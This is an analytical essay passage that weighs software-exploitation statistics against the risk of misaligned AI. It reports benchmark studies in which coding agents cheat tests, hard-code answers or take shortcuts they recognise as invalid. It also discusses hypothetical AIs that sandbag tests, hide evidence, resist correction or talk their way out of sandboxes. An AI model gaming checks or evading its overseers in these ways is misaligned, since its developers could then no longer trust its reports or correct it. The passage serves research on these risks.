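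People on LessWrong argued about this under Yudkowsky's 2026 post *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which argues that humanity gets only one shot at building a superintelligence safely. One commenter said that in war the attacker also has only one shot, and that one side often succeeds. The Maginot Line, France's chain of border fortifications, failed in 1940 because the German plan to get past it worked the first time. Another commenter collected earlier replies to Yudkowsky, including philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that people might catch AIs attempting to take over and learn from it. AI researcher Sam Marks had written that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it.

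Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he never denied people could learn from early failures. They questioned whether people would learn enough before facing an AI whose first serious attempt succeeds. A commenter who described the problem in terms of control theory added that an AI might act faster than people can respond, interfere with attempts to correct it, or hide the evidence, for instance by deliberately doing badly on tests. In the rule above, the makers' chance of noticing a failure would then fall as the AI improved. Observation therefore seems a serious obstacle to an AI of roughly human ability, but a doubtful one to a far more capable AI.

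### Removing flaws by proof

Defenders can also patch flaws or add layers of security. Patching one flaw at a time does little against this attacker, because fixing three of the four usable flaws leaves the fourth. Extra layers help less than they appear to. In the MIRI dialogue, Amber proposes encrypting a file of passwords and hiding the key, and Coral asks why she doesn't use seven keys. If an attacker had an independent one-in-ten chance of stealing each key, the chance of stealing all seven would be one in ten million. But a single bug that let the attacker read the whole disk would expose every key, so the chance of stealing all seven is at least the chance of that bug.

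Coral's solution is to store only a hash of each password, which is the output of a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The computer compares hashes when someone logs in. An attacker who reads the file has to hash likely guesses and look for a match, which often works against weak passwords. Coral therefore also adds a salt, and she still tries to keep the file unreadable in case someone breaks the hash. But for strong passwords, security no longer depends on nobody being able to read the file.

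Mathematical proof can remove whole classes of flaw. seL4, a small program that forms the core of an operating system, comes with a computer-checked proof that its code does what a written specification requires. If the proof's assumptions hold, even a superhuman attacker could not find a place where the code violates that specification. Yudkowsky himself recommends mathematical arguments wherever people can get them, because informal ones fail so often in cryptography. For example, the Germans added a reflector to their Enigma cipher machine in 1926. It scrambled each letter more times than before, but it also meant that no letter could ever stand for itself, which greatly helped the code-breakers.

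A proof still covers only what someone has written down. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as described, and Rowhammer, the memory-corrupting technique that lc mentions, violates that kind of assumption. Proofs about trained dispositions are harder, because nobody has written a specification of "wants what its makers intend" that a proof could use. In the 2026 post, Yudkowsky says that mathematics cannot, even in principle, prove an AI safe, though a commenter who quoted the line partly disagreed. For now, proof seems to offer at most a sandbox with no bugs in its code. That wouldn't stop the AI from persuading someone to let it out. Yudkowsky notes that, as security professionals know, the best way to get a password is often to phone someone and pretend to be from the IT department.

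## Whether more capable attackers have raised the exploitation rate

If attackers neglect most flaws because using them takes skilled labor, they should neglect fewer once skilled labor becomes cheap. Nobody can test this on a superhuman AI, but a weaker test began in 2026, when AI models became able to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities and both criminals and defenders started using the models. So far attackers are using somewhat more flaws than before, but the number of known flaws has grown much faster.

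### How capable the models are

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has two "cyber ranges", simulations in which a model must carry out a multi-step network attack. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the institute reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete both. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave only selected partners access.

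Anthropic has an interest in publicizing the result, but other models have similar skills. The computer security writer Bruce Schneier notes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) that the institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable, and that model was already generally available. The company Aisle also reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

A cyber range measures only some of the factors that determine whether a real attack happens. The testers choose the target and tell the model to attack it, so the test helps estimate two terms in the earlier decision rule, the chance of success and the cost. It doesn't measure what a break-in is worth to a criminal or what else the criminal could do with the time, and those two terms account for much of why criminals leave flaws unexploited.

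In May 2026 Google announced the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working exploit for a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the group planned to use it against many targets at once, but that its own errors probably disrupted the plan. CyberScoop adds that Google had not established whether AI also discovered the flaw. One sign that AI wrote the exploit was a made-up severity rating in the code.

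### Flaws that AI found

In VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026, Garrity tested whether attackers favor the flaws that AI finds. He combined a list of vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic with one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, for a total of 1,061. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, compared with 1.4 percent of all vulnerabilities in the same period. Garrity concludes that attackers are no more likely to use a flaw because an AI found it.

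The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because the 1.4 percent includes old CVEs. Judging by their ages, about 191 to 347 of the 495 newly exploited flaws were published in the same half-year, or 0.5 to 1 percent of that half-year's CVEs. If most of the AI-discovered flaws are equally recent, attackers have used them slightly more often than other new flaws.

That difference could easily be chance. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent. A higher rate could also reflect which software people use AI to examine. Help Net Security reports that half of the vulnerabilities Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26 percent of the others. Google's researchers attribute this largely to where people point the tools, since research programs tell AI agents to audit important infrastructure.

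A more serious limitation is that almost all of the 1,061 are flaws that somebody found and announced. A criminal whose AI finds a flaw has no reason to report it or credit the AI. Garrity's figure therefore measures how often attackers use flaws that defenders found with AI and published, and gives almost no information about how often attackers use flaws their own AI finds.

Disclosing a flaw can still help attackers a great deal. An AI research agent made by the company Hacktron found a severe flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google regards such cases as an early indicator, not an established trend.

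### Project Glasswing

The largest published set of AI findings comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 50 partners use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Two months later Garrity could match 126 of them to published CVEs, and he knew of attacks on one of those, a flaw in the web publishing program Ghost.

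The relevant exploitation rate is one in 126, or about 0.8 percent, rather than one in 23,019. Anthropic keeps most of its findings secret until the software's maintainers have had time to fix them, so attackers could exploit those flaws only by finding them independently. If attackers exploited these 126 CVEs at VulnCheck's overall rate of 1.4 percent, there would still be a 47 percent chance of seeing one case or none, so the lower rate is unremarkable.

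Garrity also complained in July that Anthropic had added nothing to its public ledger since launching it. That is no longer true. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May totals for a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) has published newer ones:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
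| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

By November there were 230 CVE records for these findings. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't track how many of the flaws attackers have exploited. If the rate were 1.3 percent, the number would be about three.

Not all of the candidate findings are usable flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by November and confirmed 94.2 percent as real. But Anthropic counts a finding as real even if somebody had already reported it, or if it is in code that an attacker can't normally reach. Flaws in such code resemble flaw E in the earlier example, which no attacker can use.

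Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives other reasons to discount the totals. Of the flaws that Claude and the maintainers had both rated, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3 percent that severe. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received five findings and confirmed one as a vulnerability. In late August, the dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, but the ledger behind it marked only 202 as fixed. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't document. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company has since corrected some totals, which fell between October and November because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

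By Garrity's count, somebody else had fixed 18 of the revealed findings before Anthropic reported them. This matters more for the objection than some of Garrity's larger numbers. Independent searchers do find the same flaws, at least sometimes, so a criminal with a capable model might find them too. More than 4,400 reported findings had no known patch in November. Anthropic says human review is what slows reporting, and some maintainers have asked it to send fewer reports because they can't keep up.

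### Time to exploitation

Attackers seem to have become faster. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

But Garrity also reports that attackers used about 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to the 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The share with evidence of attacks on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9 to 23.4 percent. Since attackers used about as many CVEs in the first month as before, the lower median must come from flaws they started using later.

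Growth in the number of CVEs could by itself explain part of the fall in the median delay. Suppose attackers start using one CVE in 500 when it is two months old and another one in 500 when it is two years old. If the number of CVEs published each month stayed constant, young and old flaws would be equally common among each month's newly exploited ones. If that number had doubled in the meantime, there would be two young flaws for every old one, and the median delay would drop from somewhere between the two ages to two months, although no attacker had become faster.

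The number of CVEs published per month rose from 4,275 in January 2026 to 17,004 in October, according to *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch notes that a large jump coincided with the announcement of Mythos Preview.

Other companies publish much shorter times. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. Fewer than 40 percent of the cases on VulnCheck's list began within a month, so both companies' figures can be right only if they count different flaws. A study of prominent new vulnerabilities will tend to find quicker attacks than a list that includes decade-old flaws. Both companies' figures describe only how quickly attackers used the flaws they did exploit, not the chance that attackers will ever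 use a flaw.

Attacks may be more frequent. CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026) reports that the Russian security company Kaspersky saw 21 percent more Windows users and 37 percent more Linux users encounter exploits in the third quarter than in the second. These figures count attacked users, not distinct flaws, so they could rise even if criminals only reused old exploits more widely.

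More exploit code is also in circulation, though much of it is worthless. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, 87 percent of the number for all of 2025. When they rejected a posting on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, it was most often because it contained no exploit. Fake exploits written by AI now regularly appear for well-known flaws. A published demonstration used to be a good sign that attackers would use a flaw, but it will probably become a weaker one as fakes accumulate.

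### Signs of an increase

Google's records are the best evidence that capable tools are raising the *number* of exploited flaws, if not the rate. Besides the growth in the monthly total, Google saw attackers use 75 flaws that it rates high-risk in the first eight months of 2026, against 28 in all of 2025, or about four times as many per month. However, ITPro reports that disclosures of high-risk flaws also rose, from 131 in January to 350 in August, so attackers had many more to choose from.

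Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and published details, which would help them attack owners who haven't updated yet. This conjecture about the cause concerns flaws that are already public.

A rise in zero-days would be a better sign that attackers are finding new flaws themselves. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 zero-days in use in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Google's average of 11 a month in 2026 would amount to about 132 for the year, more than in any of those years. But 22 zero-days came in August alone, and the average without that month is between nine and ten, so this is weak evidence of a rise.

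Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gave ITPro two possible explanations for why zero-days had increased so little. AI models may not yet be good at finding important new flaws, or governments and exploit brokers may be using AI to find them and keeping quiet. He considers secret use less likely because so many researchers are hunting for zero-days with the same tools. But secret use would take time to surface. Bilge and Dumitraş found that zero-day attacks stayed hidden for 312 days on average. An attack that began when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and stayed hidden that long would come to light in February 2027.

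### Two explanations and their predictions for 2027

One explanation for the modest increase, from Grossman, is that finding flaws was never what held attackers back. This fits Allodi and Massacci's model of attackers as work-averse. Garrity takes a similar view, calling AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", though he also says the risk isn't imaginary.

Even where effort keeps criminals from exploiting a flaw, cheap AI may not lead them to exploit it. In the earlier example, criminals ignored flaw B because its net gain was 5 and phishing offered 10. Suppose that AI cuts the cost of using B from 15 to 6, raising its net gain to 14. Criminals would switch to B if phishing still offered 10. But if they also use AI for phishing and its return rises to 15, they will go on ignoring B.

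The other explanation is that the 2026 figures come too early and cover mostly defenders. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) notes that Glasswing began in April and similar programs from Microsoft and OpenAI in May, so VulnCheck's half-year of data covers only two or three months of them. Software makers are finding many of the new flaws themselves. Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, up from 309 in July 2025. Each fix adds to the count of published vulnerabilities and removes a target for attackers, so heavy use of AI by defenders lowers the exploitation rate regardless of what attackers do.

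The two explanations predict different numbers for 2027:

| Measure | 2026 so far | If finding flaws never held attackers back | If the 2026 data came too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| New exploited vulnerabilities on VulnCheck's list | 495 in six months | about 1,260 in the year | up to about 2,900 in the year |
| CVEs exploited within 31 days | about 200 in six months | still about 200 per half-year | several hundred per half-year |
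| Zero-days seen by Google | 11 a month | 100 a year or fewer | well over 130 a year |

The figure of 1,260 is based on the assumption that VulnCheck's list keeps growing by 10 percent every half-year, as it did in early 2026. The figure of 2,900 is based on the assumption that monthly CVEs stay around October's 17,004 and that attackers use 1.4 percent of them. Both are rough calculations, not forecasts. VulnCheck may also find more cases by looking harder, which would push the result toward the higher figure even if attackers' behavior didn't change. Google's researchers expect both disclosures and exploitation to keep growing in the short to medium term, but give no number.

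A high count in 2027 would support the main objection, because it would show that attackers exploit neglected flaws when skill is easier to obtain. A low count would be weaker evidence against it, because today's attackers are still people who want money or secrets and can choose among victims. AI has reduced their cost *c* without changing what they value, and it may have improved their alternatives. An AI trying to get around its own constraints would have few alternatives, so its behavior could differ sharply from theirs even if the exploitation rate never rose again. The 2026 data are a fair test of whether easier search alone changes attackers' behavior, and so far it has changed their behavior only a little.

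### Defenders with the same tools

Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) that skilled AI could also lower the exploitation rate by leaving fewer flaws to exploit. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it until somebody notices, but a defender who finds it first can remove it for good. The 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox with Mythos Preview's help can no longer be exploited in updated copies. If software makers routinely run such searches before release, new programs might have no flaws that are easy to find.

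Schneier expects the transition to be dangerous. Much old software, such as the code inside cameras and industrial machines, has nobody to update it, and repairing a flaw takes more testing than exploiting it. He also isn't sure how well AI will write secure code, because it learned from so much insecure code. Attackers can use one flaw against every system that has it, while defenders have to cooperate to get the same benefit from finding it. And he expects attackers who can't get through the software to target the people who use it. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, likewise predicts that code will be harder to exploit than ever after a "critical window of risk". The Glasswing totals are consistent with such a window, since only 629 of the 5,087 reported findings had a known patch by November.

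Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a stronger version of the argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). The essay responds to a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills everyone by 2030, partly by defeating all human defenses. He thinks the long-run balance in computer security strongly favors defense, because if everyone has good bug-finding AI, developers will find the bugs before they release the code. He allows that in the short term, an attacker with sole access to a superhuman bug-finder would find many bugs.

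Buterin's best point is that someone who believes millions of superhuman AI copies could break any system should also believe that they could write one without such holes. If they can't, he says, people should reconsider how powerful superintelligence would be. This doesn't quite follow, because securing a program is harder than breaking it. But it does show that an argument from superhuman skill can't assume that only attackers have that skill. His chart of falling bug rates is weaker support, because he had an AI tool compile it and it assumes that programmers use the best security techniques.

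The argument applies only partly to alignment. Buterin expects two kinds of flaw to survive widespread AI bug-finding. One is in code that doesn't matter much for security, where people will prefer more features to fewer bugs. The other arises "because human intention is itself very complicated", so the hard part is working out what people want. Most alignment flaws in trained dispositions are of this second kind. A defender's AI could check a sandbox for bugs much as it checks a browser, but to check another AI's goals it would need a description of human intentions that nobody has yet written.

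Defenders would also need an AI about as capable as the one they were checking. Buterin says defense is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead and nobody else keeps up. A company testing its newest and most capable model almost always lacks an equally capable AI to check it with, unless it trusts the model to report its own flaws.

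## Whether an AI would attack its own constraints

Asking a model to report its own flaws makes sense only if the model is not trying to use them, and the main objection also depends on whether it is. In the example of the five flaws, the AI used none of them when none offered it anything. Critics therefore reply that the objection assumes its conclusion, because it starts with an AI that is trying to defeat its constraints. Such an AI is already misaligned, and the two sides disagree about whether AIs will turn out that way.

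It is circular to argue that alignment will fail because the AI will attack its constraints, since an AI that attacks them is already misaligned. The argument that a small failure will grow into a large one avoids this problem. If training gives an AI a goal slightly different from the intended one, that flaw matters even if nobody exploits it, and it gives the AI a reason to look for other flaws in whatever stops it from pursuing the goal. Software exploitation rates might help to estimate how many of those other flaws the AI would use, but not how often the original flaw arises.

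### Training has no adversary

Quintin Pope gives the best-known version of the reply in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. A security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers learn which ones get through and switch to those. But a training method that gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time doesn't become less reliable with use, because gradient descent does not adapt to get around it. Pope thinks such a method would be very close to a full solution.

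Suppose an email filter stops 99 of the 100 known kinds of attack. Once every attacker uses the hundredth kind, the filter stops nothing. With a training method that works 99 percent of the time, developers should expect about one bad model in the first 100 runs and about one more in the next 100. Even one could be too many, and the chance of at least one in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. This is why Pope would also have several models check one another.

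The method's 99 percent rate also holds only while the runs stay similar. It could work worse on more capable models even if nothing is working against it, just as a medicine tested on adults may fail in children. Pope expects new ways of making AI more capable to work with existing alignment methods after some ordinary engineering. One of his examples is training in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own future training data. Anthropic used a version of this training to make its models better behaved.

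Some alignment researchers believe that training does have an adversary. They argue that gradient descent may produce a network containing an optimizer with its own goal, and that this optimizer could manipulate the rest of training. Pope rejects this, partly because he thinks such an optimizer would have few ways to influence the process. He also asks whether a person's visual cortex could secretly turn against the job of modeling what the person sees. A commenter agreed that this would be strange, but thought that higher-level parts of the mind do something like it fairly often, as when people hold on to a harmful, self-perpetuating story about themselves. Neither the visual cortex comparison nor the reply is strong evidence about neural networks.

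### Steering away from bad inputs

Users attack chatbots, but Pope points out that ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations toward situations in which it would break its rules. He adds that no human is perfectly robust either. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, and this doesn't mean that everyone has bad values. To Pope, the important difference is whether a person or an AI seeks or avoids the inputs that would break its values. People try hard not to be tortured, and an AI that knew it was vulnerable and didn't want to be exploited would similarly try to protect itself.

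If Pope is right, a capable AI's skill could help its makers. The value of a successful attack, *V* in the decision rule, would be negative for such an AI, so a constant, low-effort search for its own flaws would produce a list of things to repair. Pope thinks giving an AI this kind of preference is far easier than making it immune to every attack.

Pope's evidence that models already have the preference is weak, though. It is only that ChatGPT and GPT-4, when asked, said they would rather not have users trick them into breaking their rules. Developers train chatbots to give answers like that, and Pope concedes that these models could do nothing to make themselves more resistant to such tricks.

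One commenter proposed applying the idea by giving an AI a good core of human values, teaching it to recognize experiences that would erode them, and then making it more capable. The commenter compared this to avoiding addictive drugs. Another replied that the plan relies on the AI's self-protection staying strong as its abilities grow, and that anyone who could identify the core values and the corrupting experiences would already have solved the problem. Also, an AI can avoid only the inputs it recognizes as harmful, so it might not object to a loophole that looked like a good way to do its job.

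### An AI that thinks back

The commenter who had defended the security mindset found Pope's argument frustrating. They argued that ordinary software is passive, while security deals with opponents who are "thinking back". Because the purpose of AI research is to build something that thinks, they saw the threat as coming from the AI itself.

Pope had already conceded much of this. His post says that a sufficiently catastrophic alignment failure would create an adversary, the misaligned AI itself. He denies only that this possibility makes today's work on values adversarial, since a misaligned AI can't affect research done before it exists. In the comments he agreed that a misaligned AI would reason against its developers and that a security mindset would then be appropriate.

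Both sides agree that if training produces a highly capable misaligned AI, its makers will have an intelligent opponent. They disagree about how often training will produce such an AI. The commenter believes that most combinations of scoring method and training data that produce a capable AI will produce a misaligned one.

Pope thinks that the range of AIs people could realistically build is small and fairly close to human minds. Part of his evidence is an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers by varying only 40 of them. This suggests that trained networks differ from one another in fewer ways than their size implies. It isn't evidence that the networks have good goals, because the AIs within a small range could still have bad ones.

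Yudkowsky uses ice cream as an example of training gone wrong: evolution shaped human tastes when there was no ice cream, and people now prefer it to the foods those tastes evolved for. Pope says this is no mystery, because people eat ice cream, their brains reward them for it, and they want more. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding bad actions in AI, which he admits may be difficult. The commenter answered that this amounts to telling developers to use a perfect reward, and that once an AI leaves its training data, its makers no longer choose its experiences.

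### Rohin Shah and the defender of MIRI's view

A similar disagreement appears in the comments on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a LessWrong post. The post argues that AI differs from other engineering because its goal is to create optimizers more powerful than people. An ordinary bridge built slightly wrong may fall down, but an AI built slightly wrong may be like a bridge that looks for its own weak points and hides them until it can collapse all at once. The post also questions whether understanding an AI slightly better makes it more secure, using the analogy of prisoners who are digging a tunnel in one office block and can move to the next when guards begin watching the first.

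The post responded to Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had argued that better understanding of AI mostly helps people build AI that does what they want. Shah agreed that anyone facing a powerful adversarial optimizer needs security, but wrote that "we can just not build powerful adversarial optimizers." He preferred making AIs that try to do what people want. If that proved impossible, developers could keep AIs from becoming too powerful, or not build them. He thought it very strange to accept that an AI will be hostile and far more powerful than its makers and then try to make it secure anyway.

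Shah also described ways the problem might never arise. AIs slightly smarter than people might make people more capable too, so that no AI ever got far ahead. Or people might align an AI slightly smarter than themselves, which could help align the next one, and so on.

He did not think this would be easy. A random failure could produce an adversary, which would be hard to correct, so developers would need very low failure rates. But they would have to achieve this "in the absence of adversarial optimization". For example, a tool that checks for hostile tendencies during training would have to be very reliable, but nothing would yet be trying to defeat it.

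A defender of MIRI's view replied that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating an adversary. Yudkowsky's first line of defense is an AI that doesn't want to hurt people, with physical confinement as a backup at most. He asks whether an AI would still be safe if it suddenly became all-knowing and all-powerful. If it wouldn't, he considers the design wrong, however weak the AI is now, just as a space probe has a bug even if it would crash only when all the other planets lined up. According to the defender, the disagreement is that Yudkowsky doesn't think it is easy to avoid building an adversary by accident, and he wouldn't rely on a safety plan that assumed it was.

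Shah answered that he had never thought otherwise about MIRI's aims. Other things being equal, he would like a plan without that assumption, but he expected it to take much more time and effort, and nobody knows whether there will be enough of either. He hoped that AIs would first fail in non-catastrophic ways that showed developers problems they hadn't pictured. He also said he would be much less optimistic if he expected AI to improve in a sudden jump rather than continuously.

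Neither of them relies on a hostile AI overlooking its opportunities. Shah's optimism therefore differs from optimism based on exploitation rates, which requires most flaws to go unused even when a capable adversary is looking for them.

### How often models use loopholes

Shah's hope for failures short of catastrophe has partly come true, because researchers can now watch models exploit badly designed tasks. These experiments show how often models without any obvious hostility use a loophole when they encounter one, but they can't show how often training would produce a hostile superhuman AI.

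*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the automatic tests in two existing sets of programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. One version changed a single expected answer, for example from 4 to 5, and the other added tests that contradicted existing ones. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions even if a test failed, so any model that passed had almost certainly cheated.

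GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks with one wrong answer when they came from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, but only 2.9 percent when they came from LiveCodeBench, a set of short puzzles. On the contradictory version of the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 percent. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

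Those tasks had no honest solution. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. Shortcut rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model did only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's true rate could still be a few percent.

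In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on seven models to predict values in a data table and get the best score on a public test. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but would not help on new data. In one task, the same sources appeared in both the training data and the test, so an agent could look up a source's typical value instead of predicting it. Agents used the shortcut in 57.1 percent of runs. The rate was 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5, but Kimi recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did record experiments, its rate was 46.8 percent.

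| Study | Advantage of the loophole | Share of runs that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | The only way to pass | 2.9% to 76% for GPT-5, depending on the tasks |
| Thaman | Less work for the same result | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model |
| Prasad and colleagues | A better score than honest work can reach | 20.8% to 76.1%, depending on the model |

The decision rule for human attackers fits much of these results if *A* is what the model gets by working honestly. When honest work can't pass, *A* is close to zero and models often cheat. Most models leave the loophole alone when honest work earns full marks and cheating would save only effort. The three studies used different models and definitions of cheating, so the comparison is only suggestive.

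Results also vary within studies. Prasad and colleagues found that cheating fell from 70.7 percent on tables of 100 rows to 47.9 percent on tables of 100,000 rows, probably because honest prediction gets easier with more data. But in their task with random labels, where honest work could do no better than a coin flip, agents cheated in only 16.3 percent of runs. The researchers had told agents not to use the test answers directly, and their judges did not count looking at the answers as cheating if the agent left them out of its final solution.

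These rates are much higher than the 6.4 percent of CVEs in the EPSS records that anyone ever attacked, but the two measure different things. The experiments measure how often a model uses one flaw that researchers have placed where the model can easily find it and use it with almost no effort. The closest software figure is for vulnerabilities with an exploit in a ready-made toolkit, of which attackers exploited 37.1 percent.

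### Instructions, access and training

Instructions can greatly change these rates. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench puzzles, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 percent to 1 percent by telling it to stop and explain when it found a faulty test. With the same strict wording, o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time. The effect was smaller on the software repairs, where GPT-5 cheated in 66 percent of tasks under looser instructions and 54 percent under strict ones. Giving the models a specific phrase they could use to end the task and ask for a human lowered GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

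Prasad and colleagues had less success. In half their runs they added a rule against shortcuts that would not work on new data, and the average cheating rate fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change, falling from 62.2 to 37.8 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated somewhat more often under the rule. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference.

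The runs with the rule are better evidence of misbehavior, because without it, an agent that used every means to raise the public score was arguably doing what the researchers had asked. The rule may have worked less well than the instruction to stop because it forbade the shortcut but left the agent trying to get the best score it could.

Closing the loopholes works better than either. Thaman found that simple changes to the environment, such as removing access to files the model didn't need, cut exploits by 87.7 percent, from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, without reducing the number of tasks the models completed. But like patching, this removes only the loopholes that somebody has thought of.

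Training also seems to matter, which bears on the disagreement between Pope and his critics. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same design and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples of good answers, used shortcuts in 0.6 percent of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned mainly through reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. Their later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

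*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides similar evidence from models that its researchers trained themselves. After further training on a small game that allowed cheating, all of the models cheated more, even on a different set of programming problems. In the worst case, 41 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. Developers are right to avoid rewarding bad actions, but if their tests are imperfect, they will sometimes reward them by accident.

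### Counting and interpreting cheating

*SpecBench* (2026) compares programming agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests, and a gap between the two is not always a sign of cheating. In one extreme case, an agent passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. More often, the gap arose because an agent had written parts that worked separately but failed together. Weaker models did this more often, so a researcher who counted every gap as an exploit would overstate how much they cheat.

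*EvilGenie* (2025) found that three commercial coding agents wrote the expected answers directly into their programs in at most 2.1 percent of clearly specified problems, but in 22 to 44 percent of ambiguous ones. An ambiguous task gives a model less reason to think a particular answer is wrong, so some of this behavior may be a bad guess about what the user wanted.

Evaluators' conclusions about a model's ability can depend on how they treat cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids.

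METR mainly measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol this was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust, and it notes that prompt and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

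Even a fall in cheating would be hard to interpret. *EvilGenie* found less cheating in newer Anthropic reasoning models, but could not rule out that it had only moved to harder tasks. Thaman found that models that almost never took shortcuts on his standard tasks took more of them on harder versions. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misconduct.

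AI agents also took unauthorized actions in several incidents and safety tests in 2026, including 10 of 122 runs in an August report by the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Finishing a task and escaping control

Using a loophole to finish a task is different from looking for one to escape control. In the first case, a model happens to find a flaw that makes its assigned task easier. In the second, it pursues a goal its makers would block, and it looks for flaws in whatever blocks it, even if they have nothing to do with its current task. The main objection is about the second behavior, while the loophole experiments measure the first.

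Several results make more sense as attempts to finish a task than as attempts to escape constraints. Giving GPT-5 and o3 the option to stop and ask for help sharply reduced their cheating, and that option would offer little to a model that wanted to escape. Thaman found that the model wrote out a reason for its exploit in 72 percent of the runs that had one, often describing it as ordinary problem-solving. One model that had made up its results explained that it was prioritizing a valid submission because time was short.

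Models often recognized that something was wrong, though. Prasad and colleagues used another AI model to look for signs of this in the runs that both of their judges had called cheating. For six of the seven agents, it found that the agent had recognized the problem in 88 to 100 percent of those runs. A model that takes a shortcut it recognizes as invalid is ignoring what its users want, at least for the length of a task. This is an alignment flaw, and it shows up often, but it is far from a plan to defeat the model's makers.

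Learning to cheat on tasks might lead a model to attack its own constraints. Thaman cites research at Anthropic in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became deceptive in some unrelated tests, and sometimes acted in ways that resembled sabotage. Certain changes to the training reduced these effects. If this happens often, flawed scoring of programming tasks could help create the motive that the main objection depends on.

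Researchers could measure that motive more directly by planting a flaw that weakened a model's constraints but did nothing for its task, and counting how often the model went out of its way to use it. In all the loophole experiments described here, the loophole helped the model with its task by raising its score or saving it work.

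## From a rate per flaw to a probability for one AI system

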